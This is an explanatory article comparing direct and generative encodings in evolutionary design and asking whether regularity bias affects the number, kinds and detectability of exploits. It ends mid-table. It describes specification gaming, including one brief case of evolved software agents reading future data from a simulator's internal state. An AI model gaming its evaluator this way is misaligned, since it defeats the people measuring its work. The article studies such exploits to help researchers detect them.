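# Direct and generative encodings in artificial evolution: does a bias toward regular designs prevent exploits?

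## Evolutionary search, encodings and exploits

Evolutionary algorithms search for good designs by imitating natural selection. They keep a population of candidate designs, score each one, and make altered copies of those that score well. Researchers have used them to design robot bodies, optical lenses, repairs for faulty software, and neural networks that control robots. The method suits problems in which people can measure how good a design is but cannot say in advance how to produce a good one.

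The algorithm alters a genome, a set of data that a rule called an encoding turns into a design. In a direct encoding each part of the design has its own gene, whereas in a generative encoding one gene can affect many parts. Designs from a generative encoding therefore tend to have mirrored halves and repeated limbs.

Evolutionary search often produces exploits, which are designs that score well only because of a mistake in the simulator or scoring rule and are useless for the researchers' intended purpose. The encoding affects which designs the search is likely to find, so it could also affect how many exploits appear, what they look like and whether anyone notices them.

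### One turn of the loop

*Constrained by Design* (Miras, 2021) describes a search for simulated robots that walk as fast as possible. The robots are flat and built from box-shaped modules: a core that carries the electronics, plain bricks, motorised joints and touch sensors. A small neural network, the controller, drives the joints with wave-like signals. The body and controller together make up the phenotype, which is what the encoding builds from a genome and the simulator then tests.

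A run begins with 100 random genomes. The program builds a robot from each genome, puts it on simulated ground, lets it move for 30 seconds and records its speed. This score is the robot's fitness, and the formula that computes it is the fitness function. To select a parent, the program picks two robots at random and takes the fitter one. It then copies the parent's genome and usually mutates the copy by making small random changes. Many algorithms also use crossover, which combines pieces of two parents' genomes. Miras's program made 50 offspring per generation, then used the same two-way contests among all 150 robots to choose 100 for the next generation. Miras rewarded novel body shapes for the first 50 generations and speed for the next 100.

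Mutation acts on the genome, selection acts on the phenotype's score, and the encoding is the only link between them. No step depends on why a robot is fast, so one that slides because of a fault in the simulated friction leaves as many offspring as one that strides at the same speed.

Researchers accept that risk because testing physical robots is so slow. With 50 offspring in each of 100 generations, one run requires 5,000 trials, or about 42 hours of walking, and Miras repeated the experiment 20 times for each encoding. Someone would also have had to assemble every robot by hand from 3D-printed modules. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of small wheeled robots, gives the same reason for evolving controllers in simulation and describes the same risk, that the search may come to depend on flaws in the simulator. Roboticists call the resulting difference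 between simulated and physical performance the reality gap.

Scoring does not have to involve physics. When the phenotype is an image, the score can be a trained classifier's confidence that the image shows a given object. An evaluator is whatever assigns the score, such as a classifier or a simulator combined with a fitness function.

### Direct and generative encodings

Miras defines a direct encoding as one that represents each component of the phenotype independently in the genome, and a generative encoding as one that can reuse parts of the genome for similar or identical components. Other writers call generative encodings "indirect" or "developmental". *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings* (2014) draws the same distinction in terms of a mapping from one genome element to many phenotype elements.

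Under a direct encoding, a search for a way to make a four-legged robot walk has to discover a good leg movement four separate times. The textbook chapter *Indirect encodings* describes the traditional workaround, in which an engineer sets up the problem so that the algorithm evolves a controller for one leg and then copies it to the others with small shifts in timing. A generative encoding is meant to let the search reuse a design in this way without the engineer's help.

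Suppose a robot body is drawn on an 8 by 8 grid, where each cell either holds material or is empty. A direct encoding uses 64 genes, one per cell, each set to 1 or 0. This gives 2^64 genomes, about 1.8 × 10^19, and each produces a different body, so the search can in principle reach every body the grid allows. A mutation that flips one gene fills or empties one cell.

Real design spaces can look much like this. *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality* (Song, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) deals with soft robots laid out on a 5 by 5 grid, where each cell is empty, rigid, soft or one of two kinds of actuator. This gives 5^25 possible layouts, roughly 3 × 10^17.

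If the genome instead holds only 32 genes, for the left half of the 8 by 8 grid, and the encoding mirrors that half onto the right, the number of reachable bodies drops to 2^32, about 4.3 billion, all of them symmetric. Flipping one gene now changes two cells, one on each side, so a mutation that lengthens the left leg also lengthens the right.

The direct encoding can also produce those 4.3 billion symmetric bodies, but they are only one in 2^32 of the bodies it can produce, so a random genome will almost never yield one. Any single mutation of a symmetric body makes it lopsided. If each mutation flips one randomly chosen gene, the next one has a 1 in 64 chance of changing the matching cell on the other side, and the lopsided body has to survive selection until that happens.

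The mirrored encoding rules out asymmetric bodies, which makes it stricter than most generative encodings in use. A milder version restores all 64 genes and adds one more that works as a switch. When the switch is on, the encoding ignores the right-hand genes and mirrors the left half, and when it is off, the encoding reads all 64. Every body on the grid is reachable again, but about half of all random genomes now give a symmetric one. This encoding has a regularity bias, meaning that it tends to produce regular phenotypes more often than irregular ones before any selection has acted. A phenotype is "regular" here if a short description is enough to specify it. For example, a symmetric body takes 32 bits to describe, while an arbitrary one takes 64.

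The drawback of the switch is that flipping it can change up to 32 cells at once, while a mutation under the plain direct encoding changes at most one. An encoding has high locality if small changes to the genome cause small changes to the phenotype. Miras notes that generative encodings often have low locality, so good parents may produce very poor offspring. Saad Saoud (2026), in *The Cost of Becoming*, measured the effect on controllers for a simulated walking machine. In the median run, about 91% of small mutations left a working controller under a direct encoding, compared with about 65% under an encoding that grows the controller through a series of intermediate steps.

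Researchers sometimes differ on which encodings they call direct and which generative. In *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) evolve robots whose genome stores one side of the body and reuses it for the other, and they call this a direct encoding. By the definition used here, it is direct along each limb but generative across the midline, because one gene sets two parts. It may be more useful to ask how much an encoding reuses genes than whether to call it direct or generative.

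### Exploits and their two sources

An exploit is a phenotype that scores well in a way the experimenter would reject once they understood it. This definition depends on a person's judgement, which seems unavoidable. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from welcome inventions to undesirable tricks and say that no objective test separates them. Experimenters who want to count exploits would therefore benefit from writing down what would disqualify a design before they look at the results.

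Exploits come from two sources. The first is an error in the simulated physics, and an exploit whose score depends on such an error is a simulator exploit. Suppose the simulator checks for contact between a robot's legs and the ground but, through an oversight, not between one leg and another. After some generations, the population consists of robots with long legs mounted close together, which swing through each other and take enormous strides. A physical copy would jam at the first step because its legs would collide.

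For the other robot, suppose the physics is correct and the fitness function measures how far the robot's foremost point has moved after 30 seconds. The winning robot stands still and unfolds a long arm in front of itself. A physical copy would do the same and earn the same score. This is a fitness loophole, where a design scores well on the fitness function as written without doing what the researchers wanted, in this case walking.

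The two robots need different repairs. Adding the missing contact check stops the legs from passing through each other but doesn't affect the robot with the arm. Measuring the rearmost point instead of the foremost removes the arm's advantage, but the robot with the impossible stride keeps its score because it still covers the ground. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, group researchers' anecdotes in much the same way, with one group for badly specified fitness functions and another for bugs the search exposed. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, make a similar distinction for machine learning more broadly. They observe that researchers generally need to change what they reward if the reward is flawed, and to fix bugs or add constraints if the environment is flawed.

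They also call the boundary fuzzy, and some cases bear this out. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) searched for efficient arrangements of solar panels and got panels that floated in mid-air, because their simulator traced light but did not model support. They fixed this by adding a penalty to the scoring function for any structure with panels unconnected to the ground. Asking what would happen to the design under accurate physics is a better test for classifying the exploit than looking at where the fix was made. The panels would fall, so they count as a simulator exploit, although the fix makes them look like a fitness loophole. The penalty blocked the exploit without correcting the physics that allowed it.

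### Three claims about regularity bias

A bias toward regular designs might help prevent exploits, because an exploit may need one oddly placed cell that a mirroring genome rarely produces. But a genome that can repeat a part can also repeat an exploit. If one leg gains a little energy from a simulator error, four such legs gain more. These arguments need testing against evidence, which bears on three separate claims.

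The first claim is that exploits are rarer under generative encodings. Researchers could test this by running direct and generative encodings on the same task, with the same evaluator and number of trials, and counting the runs that end in an exploit. A clearly lower count for the generative encoding would support the claim, and an equal or higher count would be evidence against it. Saad Saoud's experiment was not about exploits, but it is a good model for this comparison. Both encodings used genomes of 34 numbers, identical starting genomes, and the same mutation and crossover. Each encoding had 30 runs of 5,760 trials.

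A low count of exploits can be misleading, however, if the generative encoding searches less well. In Saad Saoud's experiment, the median best score was 1.610 with the direct encoding and 1.270 with a generative encoding that had no growth steps. An encoding that finds fewer high-scoring designs overall will probably also find fewer high-scoring exploits. It is fairer to compare the share of exploits among designs that reach the same score.

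Small samples are another difficulty. *RoboPhD* (2026) compares three programs that evolve software agents, one of which discovered how to read future data from a simulator's internal state. The other two did not find this exploit in more than 20 preliminary runs. This may reflect a real difference between the programs, but a method or encoding that leads to an exploit in one run out of ten will still produce none in 20 runs about 12% of the time.

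The second claim is that the encoding changes the kind of exploit, which could be true even if both encodings produced the same number of exploits. For example, the claim would hold if ten runs in a hundred ended in an exploit under each encoding, but eight of the ten were simulator exploits under one and only two under the other. The exploits might also differ within one category, with some depending on a single misplaced cell and others on a pattern repeated across the whole body. Testing the claim requires sorting the exploits without knowing which encoding produced them, then comparing the proportions of each kind. If the proportions matched in a large enough sample, the claim would fail.

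The third claim is that regular designs hide exploits from the people who inspect the results. A symmetric robot with evenly spaced legs looks like something an engineer might have drawn, so an inspector may be less inclined to question it. To test this, researchers need designs that they already know to be exploits or sound, for example from rerunning them in a more accurate simulator. Inspectors would then judge a mixture of exploits and sound designs from both encodings, with equal time and information. If they missed a larger share of the exploits from the generative encoding, that would support the claim. Including sound designs shows whether inspectors can tell them from exploits or are just rejecting whatever looks lopsided. The exploits from the two encodings should also be of the same kinds, because some kinds are easier to spot than others and that alone could produce a difference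 in detection.

Each of these three claims can be true or false regardless of the other two, but the measurements are not independent. If regular designs hide exploits, researchers who count exploits by watching videos of the winners will miss more of them under the generative encoding and may wrongly conclude that they are rarer there. Even a real fall in the number of exploits could leave the experimenter worse off if more of them went undetected. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs with a direct encoding end in an exploit and inspectors miss one in ten of these, so two go undetected. If a generative encoding halves the number of exploits to ten but inspectors miss half of them, five go undetected.

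## How the main generative encodings build a design

In the grid example, the experimenter fixed how the mirroring genome reuses its genes. Most generative encodings let evolution determine which parts to repeat, where to put the copies and how much to vary them. L-systems and Karl Sims' graphs store the instructions for a part once and run them several times. Compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs) and HyperNEAT use mathematical functions whose values repeat or mirror across space.

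### Sims' graph genome

Sims, a computer graphics researcher, published an encoding in 1994 for evolving a virtual creature's body and controller together. The creatures are made of rigid boxes connected by joints, and they swim, walk, jump or follow a light. The genome is a directed graph, a set of nodes linked by one-way connections. Each node describes a kind of body part, and each connection describes how one part attaches to another.

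A node records the dimensions of the box, the type of joint that holds it to its parent (such as a hinge or a ball and socket) and how far that joint can bend before a spring force pushes back. Its recursive limit caps how many copies the node can produce when connections lead back to it. A connection records where on the parent's surface the child sits, its angle, its size relative to the parent, and whether it is a mirror image. Another setting restricts a connection to the last part in a chain, so a creature can have a tail at the end of its spine or a hand at the end of its arm.

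To build a body, the program starts at the root node, makes the part it describes, and follows each connection outward, making another part each time. If two connections lead to the same node, the program makes that part twice. If a connection leads from a node back to itself, the program makes a chain of parts until it reaches the recursive limit.

Two nodes are enough for a body with six legs. Suppose the root node, Segment, is a box 10 cm long with a recursive limit of 3, and the other node, Leg, is a box 5 cm long. The graph has three connections:

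- Segment to Segment, attached at the rear, at 0.8 times the size
- Segment to Leg, attached on the left side
- Segment to Leg, attached on the right side as a mirror image

The program first makes a 10 cm segment with a 5 cm leg on each side. The first connection leads back to Segment, so the program attaches a second segment at 0.8 times the size. The scale applies to everything attached to the segment, so this one is 8 cm long with 4 cm legs. The third segment is 6.4 cm long with 3.2 cm legs, and the recursive limit ends the chain there, so two nodes and three connections produce nine parts in total.

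A mutation that lengthens the Leg node lengthens all six legs. One that raises the recursive limit from 3 to 4 adds a segment and a pair of legs, and one that changes the scale from 0.8 to 1.1 makes the body widen toward the rear instead of tapering. The genome therefore needs only a few numbers to specify repeated parts, mirrored pairs and series that grow or shrink steadily, and a mutation can change them as a whole.

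Changing a single number cannot alter the left leg of the middle segment alone, because that leg comes from the same node and the same connection as the other left legs. To make it different, the genome would need a separate node for each segment instead of the loop, with the middle node connected to a different kind of leg.

If a graph has one node for every part and no loops, it works like a direct encoding. Sims' encoding can therefore reach any branching arrangement of boxes, however irregular, up to the number of parts the experimenter allows. It cannot join parts into a closed ring, because each part attaches to only one parent.

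The controller is part of the same graph. Each node contains a small network of sensors, neurons and effectors (outputs that apply force at the joint). Some neurons add or compare signals, while others produce a steady oscillation. When the program copies a body part, it copies this circuit too. If the Leg node contains an oscillating neuron wired to its joint, the six-legged body gets six of these neurons with identical settings.

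The copies can still coordinate, because neurons in one part can receive signals from the parts directly attached to it and from a central group of neurons that the program copies only once. One of Sims' evolved swimmers paddled with four similar flippers whose circuits were copies of one genetic description, so the search had to find the paddling movement only once.

The mutation and crossover operators also affect which designs are easy to reach. Sims' mutations alter numbers inside nodes and connections, point a connection at a different node, and add or remove nodes and connections. About 40% of offspring came from a single parent, 30% from crossover, and 30% from grafting, which copies one parent and redirects one of its connections to a node in the other parent, bringing along everything attached to that node. A fin that evolved in one lineage can thus appear in another, along with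 its controlling circuit. If the redirected connection belongs to a node inside a loop, such as Segment in the example, the new fin appears on every segment.

### L-systems

The biologist Aristid Lindenmayer introduced L-systems in 1968 as a model of how organisms develop. An L-system is a grammar that turns a short string of symbols into a longer one. It has an alphabet of symbols, a starting string called the axiom, and production rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols. At each step, the program applies the rules to every symbol in the string at once, just as cells in a growing organism develop in parallel.

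Gregory Hornby and Jordan Pollack used L-systems to evolve designs for objects and robots. The final string is a list of building commands. In one version, the commands steer an imaginary pen, called a turtle, through a three-dimensional grid, and the turtle fills every cell it passes through. It can move forward or back and turn in any direction. One pair of symbols saves the turtle's position and later returns it there, so the turtle can draw a branch and then continue the trunk.

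The symbols can carry numbers, and the rules can do arithmetic on them or test a condition before they apply. Hornby, in *Generative Representations for Evolving Families of Designs* (2003), gives a small grammar for a tree. With descriptive names in place of the original symbols, it has two rules:

- Trunk(n) becomes Whorl(1.5 × n), Rise, Trunk(n − 1), if n is greater than 1.
- Whorl(n) becomes Branches(n), if n is greater than 1.

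Rise moves the turtle up by 3 units. Branches(n) draws four horizontal branches of length n, one in each direction, and returns the turtle to the trunk after each. If the axiom is Trunk(4), the string develops as follows:

- Start: Trunk(4)
- Step 1: Whorl(6), Rise, Trunk(3)
- Step 2: Branches(6), Rise, Whorl(4.5), Rise, Trunk(2)
- Step 3: Branches(6), Rise, Branches(4.5), Rise, Whorl(3), Rise, Trunk(1)

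In step 2 the program replaces Whorl(6) and Trunk(3) at once, because rewriting is parallel. A fourth step turns Whorl(3) into Branches(3). Trunk(1) stays as it is because its parameter is not greater than 1, and the turtle ignores it. The resulting tree has 12 branches in three tiers, and the branches get shorter toward the top.

Changing the axiom to Trunk(6) gives a tree with five tiers and 20 branches, the lowest of which are 9 units long. A single grammar can therefore describe a family of designs, and the starting number determines which one is built.

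Hornby used this property to evolve tables. The grammar had to produce a table whose height in grid cells was four times the starting number, inside a space of 40 by 40 by 40 cells. A table's score was its number of top-surface cells multiplied by a measure of stability and divided by the number of cells used elsewhere. To measure stability, the program drew the smallest convex outline around the table's cells at each height and added up the enclosed areas. A separate height score ranged from 0 to 1; for example, a table 12 cells high with a target of 16 received 0.75.

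Each grammar built four tables, from the starting numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8. Its fitness was the sum of the four table scores multiplied by the sum of the four height scores. Hornby had first applied each height score only to its own table, which tended to produce grammars that did well at some heights and poorly at others. With the revised formula, all 50 runs ended with a grammar whose four tables came within one cell of the right height. Hornby also shows one evolved grammar producing tables for the starting numbers 7 and 10, which it had never been scored on.

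The same kind of grammar can build other things if it is given different commands. Hornby also evolved grammars whose commands add neurons and connections to a neural network. The networks had to determine whether an odd number of their inputs were true, and a single grammar had to produce correct networks for three, five and seven inputs. Twelve of the 50 runs succeeded. Hornby, Lipson and Pollack applied L-systems to robots assembled from standard modules in *Evolution of Generative Design Systems for Modular Physical Robots* (2001) and continued this work in *Generative Representations for the Automated Design of Modular Physical Robots* (2003).

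A short L-system can produce many repeated parts because a rule can run any number of times. It can also produce a series of parts that change steadily in size, because its rules can include arithmetic. In the tree grammar, changing the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 lengthens all the branches by a third. Copies arranged around a centre also need only a short description, since the turtle only has to turn between one copy and the next.

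Mirror-image parts can require more instructions in Hornby's encoding than in Sims'. Hornby's turtle has commands for turning but none for reflecting a part. A straight leg needs no reflection, because turning it around gives the same result. But if a limb runs forward, then turns left and then turns up, no rotation will convert it into its mirror image. The grammar then needs a second set of instructions with left and right exchanged, so a later mutation to one limb will not change the other.

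Conditions make some irregularities easier to encode. To alter one branch in the middle tier of the tree, the grammar could use a special rule for Whorl when n is between 4 and 5, which applies only to Whorl(4.5). That rule would have to list the four branches separately and change one of them. Such a rule could evolve, but it would take several mutations.

A grammar can also list every command the turtle needs without reusing any part, so an L-system with a long enough genome can produce any connected shape on the grid. In Hornby's neural network experiments, however, a grammar could have only up to 15 rules, each with three alternative replacements of up to 15 commands, for a maximum of 675 commands. The final string could contain up to 10,000 commands, and any string longer than 675 had to reuse some part of the grammar.

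L-systems can have low locality because each command starts from the turtle's current position and heading, which depend on earlier commands. After climbing the trunk, for example, the turtle must turn back to the horizontal before it draws the next tier. A mutation that deletes this turn from the trunk rule tilts the second tier, and the error carries over into the third.

### Compositional pattern-producing networks

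A CPPN is a mathematical function that takes the coordinates of a point and returns what should be there, such as a colour or an amount of material. A program produces the whole phenotype by evaluating the function once for every point, rather than by building the design in stages.

Stanley's *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* (2006) proposed CPPNs as a way to produce patterns like those of biological growth without simulating growth. In an early embryo, cells get information about their position from chemical concentrations that rise or fall along the body, and later patterns build on these gradients. A CPPN takes coordinates as input, so it can apply functions to them directly.

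The table gives the output of four simple CPPNs, rounded to two decimal places, at nine points in a row, with x running from −4 to 4. In this example, the program places material wherever the output is above 0.5, and a higher output means a thicker piece.

| Function | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian: exp(−x²/4) | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
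| Sine: sin(πx/2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Sine plus raw x: sin(πx/2) + 0.1x | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| Sine of the distance from 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve, squares x, so it gives the same value at −x and x. It produces a mirror-symmetric block of three cells in the middle, thickest at the centre. The sine repeats every four points, so it produces two identical pieces at −3 and 1. Adding a small multiple of x to the sine keeps both pieces but makes the one at 1 thicker than the one at −3, which is repetition with variation, as in the fingers of a hand.

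The last row feeds the output of a symmetric function into a repeating one. This puts one piece on either side of the centre, at −1 and 1, and a longer row would have two more at −5 and 5. "Compositional" refers to applying one function to the output of another.

The genome stores these functions as a network. Every connection multiplies the number passing through it by a weight, and every node adds up its incoming numbers and applies its own function to the total. The CPPN in the third row has a sine node between the input and the output. Its three connections run from x to the sine node (weight π/2), from the sine node to the output (weight 1), and from x directly to the output (weight 0.1). Changing the last weight to −0.1 makes the left piece thicker instead of the right, and setting it to 0 makes the two pieces identical.

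Stanley tested CPPNs with programs that displayed a set of pictures and let a person pick the parents of the next generation. In each of 20 separate runs, a picture with left-right symmetry appeared within three generations. Many of the random starting pictures lacked this symmetry, so the person's choices contributed to the result. The programs also gave the CPPNs each point's distance from the centre as an extra input. This distance is the same for a point and its left-right mirror image, so any CPPN that uses only y and this distance will draw a symmetric picture.

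In one lineage of spaceship pictures that Stanley evolved, the CPPN grew from four hidden functions (those between the inputs and the output) and 17 connections to nine hidden functions and 38 connections. The later ships gained details such as tail fins but kept their symmetry. To get repetition with variation, Stanley gave a CPPN sin(10x), sin(10y) and the distance from the centre as inputs, which produced a grid of similar motifs that differed slightly in detail. Experimenters can therefore make a particular regularity easier to produce by choosing suitable inputs.

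A CPPN can easily produce symmetry, repetition along an axis, and gradual changes across a design. Producing the same complicated limb in two places at unrelated angles is harder. A graph or grammar can store the limb once and attach it wherever needed, but a CPPN has no separate description of the limb to copy, so evolution has to find functions of the coordinates that happen to give the same shape in both places.

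An isolated irregularity is also hard for a CPPN to produce. To fill the cell at x = 3 without affecting the rest of the row, the CPPN could add a very narrow Gaussian centred there, such as exp(−100(x − 3)²), which equals 1 at x = 3 and is practically 0 in every other cell. This requires a new node with suitable weights for the Gaussian's width, position and strength. An exploit that depends on one misplaced cell is therefore possible, but a direct encoding could produce the same cell with a single mutation.

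With enough nodes, a CPPN can approximate any pattern, so it can in principle produce any arrangement of cells. But a highly irregular design may need almost as many nodes as it has irregular cells, and most searches end long before a CPPN grows that large.

Stanley (2007), in *Compositional pattern producing networks*, emphasises that a CPPN determines each component of the phenotype independently of the others. One practical advantage is that a program can evaluate the same CPPN on a finer grid to get a more detailed version of the pattern. A drawback for robot bodies is that the pieces may not be connected. For example, the sine in the table places material at −3 and 1 with empty cells between them. A turtle always leaves a continuous trail and Sims' parts are always attached to a parent, but an experimenter who uses CPPNs has to decide what to do with loose pieces.

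### How NEAT grows a network

CPPNs need a search method that can change a network's structure as well as its weights. Stanley used NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which he and Risto Miikkulainen had developed to evolve neural networks that control agents. NEAT normally begins with networks without hidden nodes, so the inputs connect directly to the output. Mutations then add nodes and connections. The search therefore starts with few weights, and the number grows only when larger networks survive selection.

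To add a node, NEAT splits an existing connection. It disables the old connection and links the new node to the nodes at both ends. The connection into the new node has a weight of 1, and the connection out of it has the old weight. In the version for CPPNs, the new node also gets a random function from a list that includes the Gaussian, the sine and the S-shaped curve common in neural networks.

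Suppose a CPPN has one input, x, connected to the output with a weight of 1. At the points −1, 0 and 1, its outputs are −1, 0 and 1. If a single mutation splits the connection with a Gaussian node that computes exp(−x²), the outputs become 0.37, 1 and 0.37, which makes the pattern symmetric. One more mutation can undo this by connecting x straight to the output, which makes the two sides unequal again. A CPPN can therefore gain or lose symmetry easily, whereas the mirrored half-grid in the earlier example could never lose it.

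Networks with different structures are hard to combine because it is unclear which parts correspond. NEAT gives each new connection a number when it first appears, and offspring inherit the number along with the connection. If one parent has connections 1, 2 and 5 and the other has 1, 2 and 3, crossover can match connections 1 and 2. The child takes each matched connection from either parent and the unmatched ones from the fitter parent.

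NEAT also groups similar networks into species, and a network competes mainly with members of its own species. A new node often lowers a network's score at first because its weights are not yet adjusted. Without species, selection would usually remove the larger network before it could improve. In the CPPN version, networks whose nodes use different functions count as less similar.

The genome grows gradually. In *Generating Large-Scale Neural Networks Through Discovering Geometric Regularities*, Gauci and Stanley (2007) gave each offspring a 3% chance of gaining a node and a 10% chance of gaining a connection, and ran the search for 300 generations. A lineage that kept every addition would gain about nine nodes and 30 connections on average, not counting the connections created when a new node splits an existing one. The genome is still small after a full run, which favours patterns that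 a few functions can describe.

### HyperNEAT

Gauci and Stanley introduced HyperNEAT to evolve large neural networks. It uses NEAT to evolve a CPPN, and the CPPN then sets the weights of the larger network. The experimenter first gives each neuron in the larger network a position, for instance on a flat grid. For any two neurons, the CPPN takes both positions as inputs and returns the weight of the connection between them:

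weight = CPPN(x1, y1, x2, y2)

Here (x1, y1) is the position of the sending neuron and (x2, y2) is the position of the receiving neuron. Gauci and Stanley left out a connection if the CPPN's output was between −0.2 and 0.2. They scaled outputs outside this range to weights between −3 and 3, keeping the sign.

Suppose a small network has three input neurons at x1 = −1, 0 and 1, and three output neurons at x2 = −1, 0 and 1. The CPPN computes exp(−(x1 − x2)²), a Gaussian of the difference between the two positions. It outputs 1 for pairs of neurons in matching positions, 0.37 for pairs one position apart, and 0.02 for pairs at opposite ends. If the scaling is linear, these outputs become the following weights.

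| | To −1 | To 0 | To 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −1 | 3 | 0.63 | none |
| From 0 | 0.63 | 3 | 0.63 |
| From 1 | none | 0.63 | 3 |

The CPPN has three connections: one from x1 to the Gaussian node with a weight of 1, one from x2 to the same node with a weight of −1, and one from the node to the output. These three genes determine nine possible connections in the larger network. With 100 input neurons and 100 output neurons, the same three genes would determine 10,000.

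If an object activates all three inputs of the small network, the middle output receives 0.63 + 3 + 0.63 = 4.26 and the outer two receive 3.63 each, so the most active output marks the centre of the object.

Gauci and Stanley evolved a larger network for a similar task. Its input was an 11 by 11 grid showing two black squares, one three times as wide as the other. Its output neurons formed a second grid of the same size, and the most active one had to mark the centre of the larger square. Each of the 121 inputs could connect to each of the 121 outputs, giving 14,641 possible connections. One common solution spread the signal from each input over the outputs around the same position, as in the small example. These signals overlapped most at the centre of the larger square.

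A CPPN that solved the task well had 24 connections on average and produced a network with 12,827. The genome was about 534 times smaller than the network it described. Gauci and Stanley then used the same CPPNs, without further evolution, to set the weights for grids of 55 by 55 cells. The resulting networks had about 8.3 million connections and located the square as accurately as the smaller ones.

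HyperNEAT can easily repeat the same local wiring across a grid, mirror it, or weaken connections with distance. The choice of inputs matters here too. When Gauci and Stanley gave the CPPNs the differences x1 − x2 and y2 − y1 as extra inputs, the search did better between generations 38 and 70, but the CPPNs without them then caught up.

What counts as regular also depends on where the experimenter puts the neurons. If a four-legged robot's controller has its left-leg neurons at x = −1 and its right-leg neurons at x = 1, a CPPN can give both sides the same wiring with a single symmetric function. If the experimenter scatters the same neurons at random, identical wiring on the two sides is no longer a simple function of position, and the CPPN may need many more nodes to produce it.

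Exceptions require extra nodes in HyperNEAT, as in other CPPNs. To change only the weight from input 1 to output 0 in the small network, the CPPN needs nodes that respond when x1 is near 1 and x2 is near 0, and stay close to zero for every other pair.

NEAT sets no upper limit on the size of a CPPN, so in principle HyperNEAT can reach any set of weights. At the sizes that evolved, it could reach very few of them. If each of the 24 connections in a typical solution takes about 42 bits to store (32 for the weight and 10 for the nodes it links), the CPPN holds roughly 1,000 bits. Specifying an arbitrary wiring pattern takes 14,641 bits, one for each possible connection. CPPNs of this typical size can therefore produce at most about 2^1,000 of the 2^14,641 possible wiring patterns.

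## What regularity bias is and where it comes from

An encoding has a regularity bias if P(x), the share of all genomes that build phenotype x, is higher for regular phenotypes than for irregular ones of the same size. An experimenter can estimate this bias by generating random genomes and counting how often each phenotype appears, without scoring any of them. Miras made a related count of the robot shapes born most often under each encoding.

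The 8 by 8 grid with a switch gene has 65 genes, which give 2^65 possible genomes. When the switch is on, the encoding ignores the 32 right-hand genes, so 2^32 different genomes build the same symmetric body, and one more builds it with the switch off. Each asymmetric body comes from a single genome. A random genome is therefore about 4.3 billion times as likely to build any particular symmetric body as any particular asymmetric one. But there are also about 4.3 billion times as many asymmetric bodies, so only about half of random genomes build a symmetric one. Even a very strong bias toward each regular phenotype does not guarantee that most phenotypes in a search will be regular.

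After the first generation, the bias also depends on mutation. Suppose a parent has a symmetric body and its switch is on. Of the 65 possible single-gene mutations, 32 give another symmetric body, 32 have no visible effect, and one turns the switch off. Under the plain direct encoding, every mutation would break the symmetry.

Processing after the program reads the genome can also change P(x). Kriegman, Cheney and colleagues (2018), in *Interoceptive robustness through environment-mediated morphological development*, evolved soft robots on a 10 by 10 by 10 lattice, using one CPPN for the shape and others for properties such as stiffness and the timing of movement. Their program kept only the largest connected piece of material, so genomes that differed only in the discarded pieces built the same shape, which made that shape more likely. Because separate networks set shape and timing, a symmetric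 body could still move asymmetrically.

### Bias and restriction

A restriction gives some phenotypes a probability of zero, whereas a bias only makes them less likely. Verbancsics and Stanley (2011), in *Constraining Connectivity to Encourage Modularity in HyperNEAT*, argue for biases over restrictions because an experimenter may not know in advance what structure the solution needs. A biased encoding can still produce an asymmetric body if selection favours each step toward it, but an encoding that forbids asymmetry cannot.

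A very rare phenotype and an unreachable one can look alike in a short run. If a phenotype has a P(x) of one in a billion, a sample of 5,000 random genomes will almost certainly miss it. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to work out from the encoding's rules whether any genome builds that phenotype.

In the walking robots of de Bruin and colleagues, the head has attachment points at the front, back, left and right, but the genome has only three: front, back and one for both sides. No mutation can put different limbs on the left and right of the head, so this symmetry is a restriction.

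In this encoding, a chain of five identical parts along a limb needs five separate entries in the genome, and no single gene adds another copy. It forces left-right symmetry but, unlike Sims' graphs, does not favour repetition along a limb. If researchers used it as the direct encoding in a test for exploits, both encodings in their comparison would produce symmetric robots, and they could miss an effect of symmetry.

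The same robots show why bias and selection need separate measurements. Matching joints on the two sides share their control settings, but one gene determines whether they move together or alternately. De Bruin and colleagues included the alternating option so that the robots could walk, yet the best robot in every run moved both sides together. One mutation can switch the gene either way, so selection is more likely than the encoding to explain why the two sides moved together.

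An encoding can have both a restriction and a bias. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) studies biomorphs, the branching figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins used to illustrate evolution. Eight genes set the directions and lengths of the lines, and a ninth sets the number of rounds of branching. Lines that lean left share their genes with lines that lean right, so every biomorph is symmetric.

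Martin and colleagues built the figures for all 46,118,408 genomes in a limited range and found that the most common of these symmetric figures were simple. The drawing rule explains why. With one round, the figure is a vertical line, and only one of the eight line genes affects it. The other seven can each take any of seven values, so at least 7^7, or 823,543, genomes build the same line. With two rounds, the figure is a Y shape that depends on three genes, so 7^5, or 16,807, genomes share each setting of those three. From five rounds on, all eight genes affect the drawing.

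### Regularity, symmetry and smoothness

Symmetry is only one way for a phenotype to be regular. The six-legged body with tapering segments is regular from front to back, though its two ends do not match. Regularity is also different from smoothness, which means that neighbouring points have similar values. A chessboard is very regular but not smooth. Gentle hills placed at random form a smooth but irregular landscape.

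Researchers often use compression to estimate how short a description could be. The Lempel–Ziv method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it forms a sequence that has not appeared before. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) averages the number of pieces from both reading directions and multiplies the result by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. A lower score means a more regular string. The table compares this score with two simpler measures for rows of 16 cells, where 1 is a filled cell.

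| Row | Mirror pairs that match | Neighbours that differ | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
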